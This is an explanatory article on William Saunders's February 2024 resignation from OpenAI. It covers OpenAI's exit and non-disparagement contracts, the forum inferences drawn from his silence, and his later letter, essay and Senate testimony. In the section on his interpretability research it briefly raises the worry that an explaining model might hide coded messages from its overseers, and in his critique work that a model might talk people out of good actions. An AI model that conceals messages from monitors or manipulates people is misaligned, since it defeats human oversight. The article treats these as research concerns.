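# William Saunders's February 2024 resignation from OpenAI and his public account of it

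## The resignation and the LessWrong comment

William Saunders is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2021 until he resigned on 15 February 2024. He worked on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. About eleven weeks after resigning, he disclosed his departure in a five-sentence comment on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the field write, but gave no reason for it. He did not explain his resignation publicly until June 2024, after journalists had revealed the contracts that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. By then several other safety researchers had also left, and his case had become part of a dispute over whether the company was careful enough in pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

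### Saunders's work at OpenAI

Saunders earned a master's degree in computer science at the University of Waterloo and worked at Google and the research lab Ought before joining OpenAI, according to a later staff biography, *William Saunders*. He joined OpenAI's Alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling systems smarter than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike led it. Business Insider's *It was their job to make sure humans are safe* (2024) quotes the announcement, which set a four-year deadline and dedicated 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far to the effort. OpenAI reasoned that its existing methods depended on people judging what a model does, and that people could not reliably judge much smarter systems.

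Saunders started working on that difficulty before the new team existed. His first project, which led to a paper in June 2022, used language models to write critiques that point out mistakes in the output of other language models. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, Saunders suggested rewarding a model for critiques that leave people unhappy with a proposed action. He conceded that this would not be enough, since a model might also talk people out of good actions.

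He then developed an idea of Nick Cammarata's into a method for using one language model to explain the neurons, or small units, inside another. The paper appeared in May 2023. One worry he discussed was that the model writing the explanations might hide coded messages in them, and he thought that catching a model doing this would be reason enough to stop and investigate.

OpenAI later promoted him to manage a team of four, which studied how such internal features work in context. The team's work led to the Transformer Debugger, a tool for examining the inside of a language model, which OpenAI released as open source on 12 March 2024, nearly four weeks after he left. As a technical researcher managing a small team, he had a close view of OpenAI's safety research, but nothing in his description of the job suggests he had a formal role in deciding what the company released.

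### From the board crisis to the Senate

OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs), which were contractual claims on future profits that carried no ownership of shares. In practice, staff could turn these into cash only at a tender offer, a sale run by the company. Vested equity is equity an employee has already earned and would normally keep after leaving. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement, which consisted of a release of legal claims, confidentiality terms and a non-disparagement agreement. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets.

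| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board removes chief executive Sam Altman, who returns within days |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what it may release |
| 15 February 2024 | Saunders resigns |
| 8 March 2024 | Altman rejoins the board |
| 11 April 2024 | OpenAI fires researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking |
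| 18 April 2024 | Forum users notice that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, has resigned |
| Early May 2024 | Saunders posts his comment |
| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resign |
| 17 May 2024 | Leike publishes his reasons; Kelsey Piper of Vox describes the exit agreement; news breaks that OpenAI has dissolved the Superalignment team |
| 18 May 2024 | Altman apologises for a clause that threatened leavers' equity |
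| 4 June 2024 | Saunders signs an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns |
| August 2024 | Saunders and Kokotajlo criticise OpenAI's stance on a California AI bill; on 30 August he publishes an essay on the race to AGI |
| 17 September 2024 | Saunders testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |

Most of the dates up to April, like those of the three projects, come from a list that a reader posted under a second copy of the comment. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running record that forum users kept at the time, covers mid-May, and Fortune (2024) reported the letter on the California bill.

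### The comment and its date

Saunders gave the date of his resignation, but the date of his comment has to be inferred. He posted the text on LessWrong and also on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, where it appears under the username William_S. An Alignment Forum profile under his full name repeats the text, so there is no doubt that he wrote it. One EA Forum reader replied that Kokotajlo had quit "last month". Kokotajlo left in April, so the reply was written in May, and a stored copy of the comment dates from 8 May. Saunders therefore most likely posted the comment in the first week of May, though it could be a few days older because the reply may not have been immediate.

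Either way, Saunders left before his team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned on 14 May. The order is easy to get wrong because the press covered his resignation only after theirs. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, correctly put his exit "earlier this year", but the same article reproduces a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that has four safety-minded people, including Saunders, leaving "over the last week or so". Saunders had resigned three months earlier, before Kokotajlo as well. Gizmodo, crediting Business Insider, gave the right month and said his reason was unclear; reporters had little to go on besides his comment.

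Four of the five sentences in Saunders's post describe his jobs at OpenAI, and the last reads: "I resigned from OpenAI on February 15, 2024." He did not give a reason, assess the company, mention a contract or name his next employer. When a LessWrong reader thanked him and asked what had prompted him to post this now, he answered "No comment." He gave the same answer on the EA Forum to someone who asked why he had posted.

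In some retellings, he says "no comment" when asked why he quit, which differs slightly from the actual exchange. An EA Forum reader asked him directly why he resigned, and he seems not to have answered.

### How readers filled the gap

Another LessWrong reader asked Saunders whether he had signed a non-disclosure agreement on leaving, and added that silence or a further "no comment" would probably mean yes. Saunders did not reply. Someone else wrote that former OpenAI employees kept going quiet when asked this question, so presumably they had signed an agreement that required them not even to acknowledge its existence or risk losing their PPUs.

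That was a prediction, since the thread began before Piper described such a contract in Vox on 17 May. Readers later edited their comments to add the news. Her report confirmed that the contract existed but did not show whether Saunders had signed it.

Some of the thread discussed whether such a clause would be enforceable. One reader pointed to a ruling by the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, against severance agreements that require secrecy about their own existence. Another, who was not a lawyer, thought the ruling left out managers, and Saunders had managed four people. A third, who was a lawyer, considered the question somewhat beside the point because Saunders would have to spend thousands of dollars on a court case to establish his rights, and would probably have to involve old friends and colleagues. This seems right. A clause that a court might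 strike down can still keep someone quiet, so doubts about enforceability do little to weaken the gag-clause reading.

Readers disagreed about why he left. One guessed that there was no single scandal to reveal, only several subtler problems that together made people leave, and compared this with the board's removal of Altman, which had also come without a clear account of any line he had crossed. Another suggested that nothing had leaked because there might be nothing interesting to leak, and that Saunders and the others might have left over ordinary office politics. A third replied that companies write such agreements to prevent leaks. If the agreements work, outsiders see no leaks whether or not there is anything to leak.

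One reader made a cleverer argument for an innocent explanation, based on how soon people at OpenAI expected AGI. The reader reasoned that someone who believed disaster was near would hardly care about PPUs or a lawsuit that would take years. Since Saunders was keeping quiet, the reader concluded that either he thought AGI was a long way off or he had not left over safety.

This is the only argument in the thread that infers his motive from his silence, and its premise is too weak to support that inference. Another reader objected that people hold a range of estimates about when AGI will arrive. A researcher who thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in three years or in twenty has good reason both to be alarmed and to keep his savings. The argument also assumes that speaking out would have changed something. If Saunders's later account is true, the argument was also wrong about his motive, because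 he said in a podcast interview covered by Futurism's *Safety Theater* that he quit over safety concerns.

### What "no comment" is evidence of

The inference to a gag clause is sound as far as it goes, and a worked example gives an idea of how far that is. All the numbers here are illustrative; nobody measured them. Suppose that before reading his reply one thought it 50% likely that Saunders had signed an agreement restricting what he could say. Suppose too that someone who had signed would answer "no comment" 95% of the time, and someone who had not would do so 30% of the time, out of discretion, dislike of attention or a wish to keep options open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

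P(signed | "no comment") = (0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.475 / 0.625 = 0.76

So the reply raises the probability from 50% to 76%, well short of proof. The result depends most on the assumption that people who are free to talk say "no comment" 30% of the time. If they say it 60% of the time, the probability drops to about 61%. Kokotajlo, the one useful comparison in the thread, suggests a lower rate. A reader who had spoken to him a week after he left reported that he had not signed at that point, and he was talking openly about his reasons. The result also depends on the starting figure of 50%, which was too low once Piper had shown that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such a contract. Starting from 80% gives about 93%.

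The silence of several former employees can be stronger evidence for the broader claim that OpenAI routinely has leavers sign a gag clause. If we start again at 50% and apply the same 95% and 30% to each of three people who decline to comment, the probability comes out at about 97%. But this treats the three silences as independent. Former colleagues who share a habit of discretion, or who follow one another's lead, would all stay quiet even without a contract, and in that case the second and third silences add much less evidence than the first.

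None of this shows why he left. A gag clause would keep someone from explaining a resignation whether they left in alarm or after a quarrel with their manager.

A similar calculation illustrates how little "no comment" reveals about his motive. Assume again a 50% chance that he signed, whatever his motive, and equal prior chances of a safety motive and a trivial one. If he signed, he says "no comment" 95% of the time in both cases. If he did not sign, assume he says it 20% of the time with a safety motive, because he would be keener to talk, and 40% of the time with a trivial one. Overall, he would say "no comment" 57.5% of the time with a safety motive and 67.5% with a trivial one, so hearing the reply should lower the probability of a safety motive from 50% to 46%. If people with grave concerns are instead more guarded, and the 20% and 40% are swapped, the probability rises to 54%. If he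 certainly signed, it stays at exactly 50%.

People who leave over safety may be more willing to refuse the contract, as Kokotajlo's case suggests. If so, a former employee's silence is slightly stronger evidence that they didn't leave over safety, though still weak.

Saunders's lack of praise for OpenAI may be slightly more informative than his lack of criticism, because a non-disparagement agreement doesn't stop a signatory from praising the company. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". Saunders wrote nothing similar, and one LessWrong reader argued that if these departures really had nothing to do with safety, saying so would have reassured a lot of people and helped OpenAI. That is a fair point, but plenty of people leave jobs without praising their employer and mean nothing by it, and someone whose contract forbade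 him to mention it might well think it safest to say nothing on the subject.

The nearest comparison is Leike, who announced his exit on 14 May with the words "I resigned", as bare a notice as Saunders's. He published his reasons three days later, and Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* that they were about safety. A single case from the same team is weak evidence about Saunders, though it bears on his motive more directly than anything he wrote in the thread.

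## The exit contracts: what the documents show

OpenAI staff accepted the condition behind the exit agreement when they received their equity, before they had seen the agreement. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement on 17 May 2024. Vox published a second report on 22 May, along with the key documents. The documents show how OpenAI turned a routine promise not to sue into a promise not to criticise, with no end date.

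### From a general release to a promise of silence

Staff held their PPUs through holding companies, under rules in the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023). By default, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. People who left lost their unvested units at once. They kept their vested units only if they delivered a "general release of claims" within 60 days. Otherwise the company would cancel those too, effective the day they left.

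A general release of claims is a common document in which the signer gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened, such as unpaid wages or discrimination. The Aestas agreement uses the term in that sense, for matters up to the day of leaving, so a new employee reading the clause would have had little reason to expect anything about criticism. But the release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The agreement exempts a few of the departing employee's rights from the release, such as the right to sue over later events, but not freedom to speak. As written, the agreement let OpenAI add terms and reject a release that omitted them.

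The added terms appear in the papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to leavers. A separation letter told them that they had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. The release itself has 25 clauses, of which these matter most:

| Clause | What it meant for someone who signed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Kept the units already vested and received nothing else |
| 6 | Gave up past legal claims, including whistleblowing claims, as far as the law allows |
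| 10 | Had to keep the terms secret for ever from everyone but a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
| 11 | Owed damages after a breach; OpenAI could also take back the units and recover its legal fees |
| 14 | Could make no "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" |
| 19 | Could change the agreement only in a writing signed by both sides |
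| 24 | Had seven days to sign before the document became void |

Piper summarised this as a lifetime ban on criticism, under which even acknowledging the agreement was a breach. The wording is slightly narrower on both points, since clause 14 includes the qualifier about harm to OpenAI's reputation and clause 10 covers the agreement's terms but doesn't mention its existence. The agreement also makes exceptions for dealings with government agencies, court orders and some rights under labour law, but not for talking to journalists or posting on a forum. Someone with a large sum at stake and no lawyer would hardly have relied on these distinctions, so Piper's summary fairly describes how the agreement worked in practice.

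Each copy of the release expired after seven days, although leavers had 60 days to deliver a signed one. Someone who missed the seven-day limit still had more than seven weeks to deliver another release, but OpenAI had to find it acceptable, and leavers could not be sure the company would offer them a second chance. Vox found the seven-day expiry in two cases. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. A second person, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to take back vested equity.

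### What a leaver stood to lose

Someone who signed and stayed quiet kept their units, though OpenAI still controlled when they could sell them. Signing and then speaking out was, on paper, the riskiest choice. OpenAI could demand the units back and seek damages, which clause 11 does not cap. Disputes went to private arbitration, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. Refusing to sign avoided the contract's duties but put every vested unit at risk.

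Kokotajlo refused. He estimated that the units he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed to a reader that this meant the family kept $15 for every $85 it gave up. He wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so refusing left him free to give his opinions but not to reveal confidential information he had learned at the company.

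Piper wrote that Kokotajlo "had to surrender" the equity, which describes the terms he faced, but he may never have lost it. He left in April, so his 60 days ended on 31 May at the earliest, and before then OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's vested units. His case is still good evidence of what refusal seemed to cost at the time, which is what matters in explaining why others stayed quiet.

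Another departing employee declined to sign the first set of papers and went to a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped warning that it could cancel his units and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. The Aestas, LLC agreement gave OpenAI that power because the manager, an OpenAI company, decided who could sell, how many units and at what price. The agreement's first page also has a warning that the company may never make a profit, so units that their owner could never sell might be worth very little.

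OpenAI had other ways to put pressure on people who left. It could buy out a former employee's units at "Fair Market Value" whenever it chose. It could also remove a member if it judged in good faith that keeping that person would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel their units. So the former employees who spoke to Vox took little comfort when OpenAI dropped any single threat.

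A threat like this can work even if the company would rarely carry it out. Suppose a hypothetical former employee has $1 million in units and sees a 10% chance of losing them by refusing to sign. Keeping the right to criticise the company then has an expected cost of $100,000, and many people would not risk most of their savings even at better odds. Vox reported that most former employees gave in.

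### OpenAI's retreat

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. People close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation", repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and apologised. Saunders thought this response played down what had happened. On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clauses were mutual. It began sending notices to former staff on 23 May, telling them that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed.

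None of the published documents records a cancellation, so Altman may well be right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units. But this is a weaker defence than it sounds, because most people signed, and OpenAI had no reason to cancel the units of those who did.

It is less clear how far the notices freed people. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from around the end of May 2024, drew replies from several former employees, who described differing notices. One commenter quoted OpenAI as stating that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Another notice released its recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. A former employee pointed out that the contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties, which left the legal status of an email uncertain. This is a real gap, but the practical risk was probably small, because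 a company can usually waive a promise made for its own benefit and it would have been very awkward for OpenAI to sue after publicly promising not to.

Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to announce their release, then realised that doing so would reveal an agreement the secrecy clause required them to keep secret. OpenAI's human resources department gave permission when asked. By the post's count, only five people had publicly reported being released, out of more than 500 who might have signed. The secrecy clause can explain only part of this, since later employees' notices were worded differently and they may not have had the same problem.

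The post cited the low count as a sign that OpenAI had not released everyone. Piper disagreed in the comments. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the notices went out had since told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common, and nobody had written to tell her they were still bound. Her evidence is better than the public count because she asked people, while the count depended on who happened to post.

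OpenAI kept control of tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this does not address what happens to those who criticise the company. In December 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees were set to sell shares to the investor SoftBank at $210 each. OpenAI was therefore not excluding former staff as a group, but the report does not establish whether it let its critics sell.

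### Whether Saunders signed

Saunders told Business Insider (*He quit OpenAI, branding it reckless*, 2024) that he had seven days after resigning to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and that he was discouraged from talking to a lawyer first. The deadline matches clause 24 and the two cases in Vox. Vox did not name the people in those cases, and Saunders could be one of them, so his account may not be a third example.

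The part about the lawyer rests on Saunders's word. Anyone who signed the release acknowledged in clause 7 having "been advised to consult with legal counsel", which is the opposite of what he describes. This is weak evidence against him, because the clause was standard text that every signer accepted regardless of what had happened. His version is believable because the emails in Vox show OpenAI pressing people who wanted time for legal advice.

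Saunders did not tell Business Insider whether he signed, or whether OpenAI later released him. He is also not among the people listed in the LessWrong post as free of the agreement. His signing and the date of any release are both unconfirmed.

The dates slightly support the view that Saunders signed, kept the promise and spoke once he could. The sixty days after his resignation ended on 15 April 2024, about three weeks before his "no comment" in May. By then, unless OpenAI had given him more time, he had either signed or forfeited his units under the contract. If he had refused and apparently lost everything, he would have had less reason to answer "no comment". He began to explain himself publicly in June, shortly after the notices went out.

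The gap of almost four months between Saunders's resignation and his explanation could also fit someone who never signed. By June, Leike had gone public, reporters were interested, and Saunders had 12 co-signatories on an open letter about the right to raise concerns. A cautious person might have waited for that support. It still looks more likely that he signed. If he did, the contract explains the delay without supposing that he found his reasons afterwards.

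A release from the non-disparagement terms would not have let Saunders publish what he knew. A former employee who had moved to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote under the LessWrong post that confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle to criticism than non-disparagement clauses, because they cover anything a person saw at the company. Confidentiality would have limited Saunders in the same way in June, and it makes his claims harder for outsiders to check.

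### What Altman and Kwon knew

Altman wrote in his apology, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had gone unnoticed.

The signatures make both accounts harder to accept, though not equally. Kwon signed the separation letter as general counsel, together with Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of staff. The letter is short and states the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. It is hard to see how a lawyer could sign it without knowing that departing employees would lose their units unless they signed a release. Kwon may have paid less attention to what else the release contained, or to how his colleagues were using it. The release went out under the name of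 Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and its first clause offers only units the person had already earned.

Altman's signature appears three times at the end of the Aestas, LLC agreement, dated 10 April 2023. Gizmodo reported that the papers suggested he did know. They certainly show that he approved a contract containing the threat, and his signature makes him responsible for the 60-day clause. But it does not prove that he had read the clause, which is on page 51 of a dense legal document. Chief executives sign many contracts without reading them to the end. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the papers.

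Lightcap was still signing exit papers with these terms on 29 April 2024. By Kwon's account, the team had noticed the problem around then or shortly before. OpenAI announced a general release only after Piper's first report.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later made a much stronger accusation. In April 2025, he filed a declaration with a brief that 12 former employees asked to submit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Goldman (2025), *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, Markov wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the agreements and how involved he was in them. Saunders was one of the 12, but the declaration was Markov's own, so the accusation should not be attributed to Saunders.

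Markov had worked at OpenAI, which gives his judgement some weight. He had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he had a financial reason to stay out of the case. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. (At least one sharp critic therefore still held his units a year after the dispute.) The passages Goldman quotes give Markov's conclusion but no direct evidence that Altman had read the clause. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before the court. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, after its lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late. Markov's accusation therefore remains untested.

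### The law then and since

OpenAI might well have lost if it had tried to enforce the agreement. The former employee at METR had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. One problem is that contract law generally requires something new in return for a new promise, and OpenAI was offering people units they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that the units had always depended on a release, but departing employees would then have argued that nobody had told them the release would require lifelong silence.

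Federal labour law probably protected Saunders less than it protected many of his colleagues. In *McLaren Macomb*, the February 2023 ruling that LessWrong readers had discussed, the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering employees a severance agreement with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. But the law behind that ruling does not cover supervisors, and Saunders probably counted as one if he had real authority over his team's work. If so, the release's exceptions for labour rights would have given him little protection.

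California's SB 53, a law for AI developers that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an interpretability researcher like Saunders might not qualify. It also does not protect forum posts or newspaper interviews. OpenAI's 2024 release already had an exception for government agencies, so SB 53 would have done little about the release's limits on speaking in public.

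Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports to Congress as well as to regulators and employers, and workers could not sign the protection away in a contract. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025 and will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

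## Saunders's own explanation, June to September 2024

Saunders gave his reasons over fifteen weeks, in an open letter, several interviews, an essay and a Senate hearing. He went through his reasoning step by step only in the essay.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024) called on AI companies to let current and former staff speak about risks. Saunders was one of 13 signatories. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

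The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments and have no duty to tell the public. Staff could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law offers little help because it mostly protects people who report something illegal, and many of the risks are not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

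1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

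In their last and boldest request, the signatories accepted that staff should use a company's anonymous channel first, but only once the company had one. Saunders was still bound by confidentiality, so the request had practical consequences for him.

The letter does not explain why any signatory left. Saunders began to explain his own departure the same week, when he told Business Insider that OpenAI had "not adequately addressed" concerns he raised at the company. (The copy on the outlet's Indian site carries a July date.) He worried about large-scale disaster, up to human extinction, from systems that improve themselves or help someone build weapons. He saw a "good chance" of reducing such risks if companies worked slowly and carefully, but did not think OpenAI was behaving responsibly.

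He also attributed the four principles to the exit agreements and the firing of an employee who had raised safety and security concerns. He evidently meant Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired eight weeks after Saunders resigned. The firing therefore could not have been a reason for Saunders's resignation, though it helps to explain the letter.

Another interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety*, followed on 7 June. Its programme notes attribute his departure to "systemic issues", which fits what he said elsewhere but is too vague to test.

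### Apollo and the Titanic

In July, Saunders appeared on a podcast hosted by the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said that while at OpenAI he had sometimes asked himself whether the company was more like the Apollo space programme or the Titanic. "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI," he said. That remark is the theme of Tangermann's Futurism article on the interview, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*.

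Saunders's comparison of the Titanic and Apollo 13 is about preparing for failure. People called the Titanic unsinkable, and it sailed with too few lifeboats. When Apollo 13 ran into serious trouble, NASA had enough redundancy to bring the crew home. Saunders thought OpenAI was on course to change the world, but Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left* quotes him as saying that its priorities when it released things were "more like a product company". One of the "lifeboats" he wanted was a willingness to delay new models so that researchers had time to work out what harm the models could do.

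Business Insider pointed out to Saunders that Apollo also had safety failures. He replied that no new technology comes with zero risk and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps". That is a sensible answer, but it makes the analogy less informative, because OpenAI's managers would presumably have said they were already taking reasonable steps. The disagreement is over what counts as reasonable, which Saunders did not address until the essay.

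His complaint about "newer, shinier products" also echoes Leike, who had used the phrase "shiny products" in May. The two men worked on the same team and may well have reached the same view separately, but the wording does not show what Saunders was thinking in February.

### The reasoning in "Principles for the AGI Race"

Saunders began *Principles for the AGI Race* by imagining himself as a physicist in the 1940s. He thought he might have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler getting the bomb first, and hoped he would have resigned once that danger had passed, as Joseph Rotblat did. He did not trust himself to pick whichever action seemed likely to have the best consequences, because someone inside such a project may have bad information or absorb the views of colleagues. There were plausible arguments about consequences both for building the bomb and for dropping it. He looked instead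 for rules that would limit the damage if he was wrong.

Saunders arrived at eight principles. People facing a decision that risks disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. People in a race should decide in advance when they would stop, keep checking how close their rivals are, weigh how bad it would be for a rival to win, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. Nobody should give power to people or structures that cannot be held accountable. Anyone who can no longer uphold their own principles should notice this, and the safest default is then to leave.

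Saunders put rough numbers on "overwhelming". He wrote that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a serious risk, but that benefits ten times as large might, if the people making the estimate were confident that they were not off by a factor of ten. If a company estimates a ratio of 10 but has overstated the benefits and understated the harms, each by a factor of three, the true ratio is only 10/9, or about 1.1.

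He also ranked the kinds of evidence a developer might offer. He put mathematical proof first, though he considered it impossible for AI. Further down, he put a "safety case", an argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen. He wanted the scientific community to accept this argument and testing to support it. He put "vibes" last, meaning the impressions of people who had tried the system a little. He thought it unacceptable to patch a single dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause.

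Saunders's example of good evidence was the calculation that the first nuclear test, Trinity, would not ignite the atmosphere. A reader objected that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking it until the day of the test, so they could hardly have considered the matter settled. The correction is fair and helps Saunders's argument. He had already conceded, in a comment on his Alignment Forum profile, that no safety case for AI was likely to be as reliable as those calculations. He expected companies to justify releases partly by their benefits, and wanted them to argue this carefully instead of trusting "CEO vibes".

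Saunders first noticed warning signs in how OpenAI's leadership made decisions about its models at the time. He suggested approaches that he could have accepted and that he thought would reflect the values of other staff, but he felt that those in power ignored him.

Saunders began to think about the principles when OpenAI was discussing its Preparedness Framework. The draft rated systems by how much they could help with cyberattacks, persuasion, or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and by how far they could act on their own. The top rating, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger humanity as a whole, such as one that could set off runaway self-improvement by doing AI research without people. Saunders thought much of this was useful, but he was disturbed that the first draft did not state whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be Critical.

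A senior executive then asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders took this to mean that OpenAI might knowingly put the world at risk if it thought doing so was right.

The question is less damning than it first sounds, because Saunders's own rule could justify a dangerous release if the evidence of benefit were strong enough. He wrote that he could imagine accepting the Trinity test as it happened. So he and the executive might have agreed that an exception was conceivable. They seem to have differed over whether a company may grant itself that exception, using its own estimate of the risks and with a great deal of money at stake.

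Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing systems rated High or Critical unless it could bring the rating down. OpenAI made the commitment, and he gave the company credit for it. But this did not settle the matter for him, because the CEO still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough to release. A Safety Advisory Group would advise the CEO, who could override it, and it was unclear whether anyone outside the company would be involved.

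Saunders also saw no serious attempt to follow his principles on racing, even as the company's plans kept growing. He later softened this, giving partial credit for one failed attempt at an alternative and pointing to the "merge and assist" clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it. He thought the clause mostly unrealistic.

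In the essay, Saunders suggested that a lab leaving the race could concentrate on products and on making models of fixed capability more reliable. This is compatible with his complaint on the podcast that OpenAI behaved like a product company. He had no objection to selling products, but he did object to running a project as dangerous as AGI with the habits of a product company.

The November 2023 board crisis then led Saunders to lose trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the good faith of OpenAI's leadership. He did not side with the board against Altman. He also did not explain how the crisis related to the framework, but the connection is easy to see. If the CEO can overrule his safety advisers, the obvious remaining check is a board that can remove him, and OpenAI's board had just tried to do so and failed.

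### Causes and later confirmation

Saunders wrote that his discomfort eventually reached the point where he felt he needed to resign. Of the items on his list, the decisions about current models, the arguments over the framework and the board crisis came before 15 February 2024. The resignations of Sutskever and Leike, the end of the Superalignment team and OpenAI's removal of the head of its Preparedness team came later. He cited departures and the removal as signs that things had got worse, and they may be, but they could not have been reasons for his resignation in February.

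Saunders had already decided to leave OpenAI when he received the exit agreement. He had planned to leave "mostly" quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. He wrote that the agreement "broke my trust completely and confirmed my fears". He could not imagine trusting an organisation with AGI if it threatened departing employees' equity in this way and hid the terms from current staff.

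The agreement helps to explain why Saunders spoke out, but he was still answering "No comment" in May. The agreement itself may have held him back, and part of what he objected to, OpenAI's "deflecting and minimizing when the story started to come out", happened only that month. If he meant to leave quietly anyway, his early silence is somewhat weaker evidence of a gag clause than it looked to readers at the time.

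Saunders also saw a danger that OpenAI could fire a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then press that person into an agreement barring them from discussing the dispute with the public or the government. He was right about the public, and this was a weakness in a system that relied on advisers to object. He overstated the restriction on talking to the government, because the release made an exception for agencies, though a worried former employee might not have relied on it.

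### The Senate testimony

On 17 September Saunders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The other witnesses included Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that removed Altman (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). In his written testimony, Saunders said he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

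The words "by themselves" repeat the main point of the essay. Saunders told the senators that if any organisation builds technology that puts everyone at risk, the public and scientists must help decide how to limit that risk. He wanted third-party testing, independent oversight and legal protection for whistleblowers. He was also worried about time, because he thought a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years.

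Saunders testified that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not claim that anyone had done so. The essay does not mention these weaknesses. He also testified that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that the Superalignment team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

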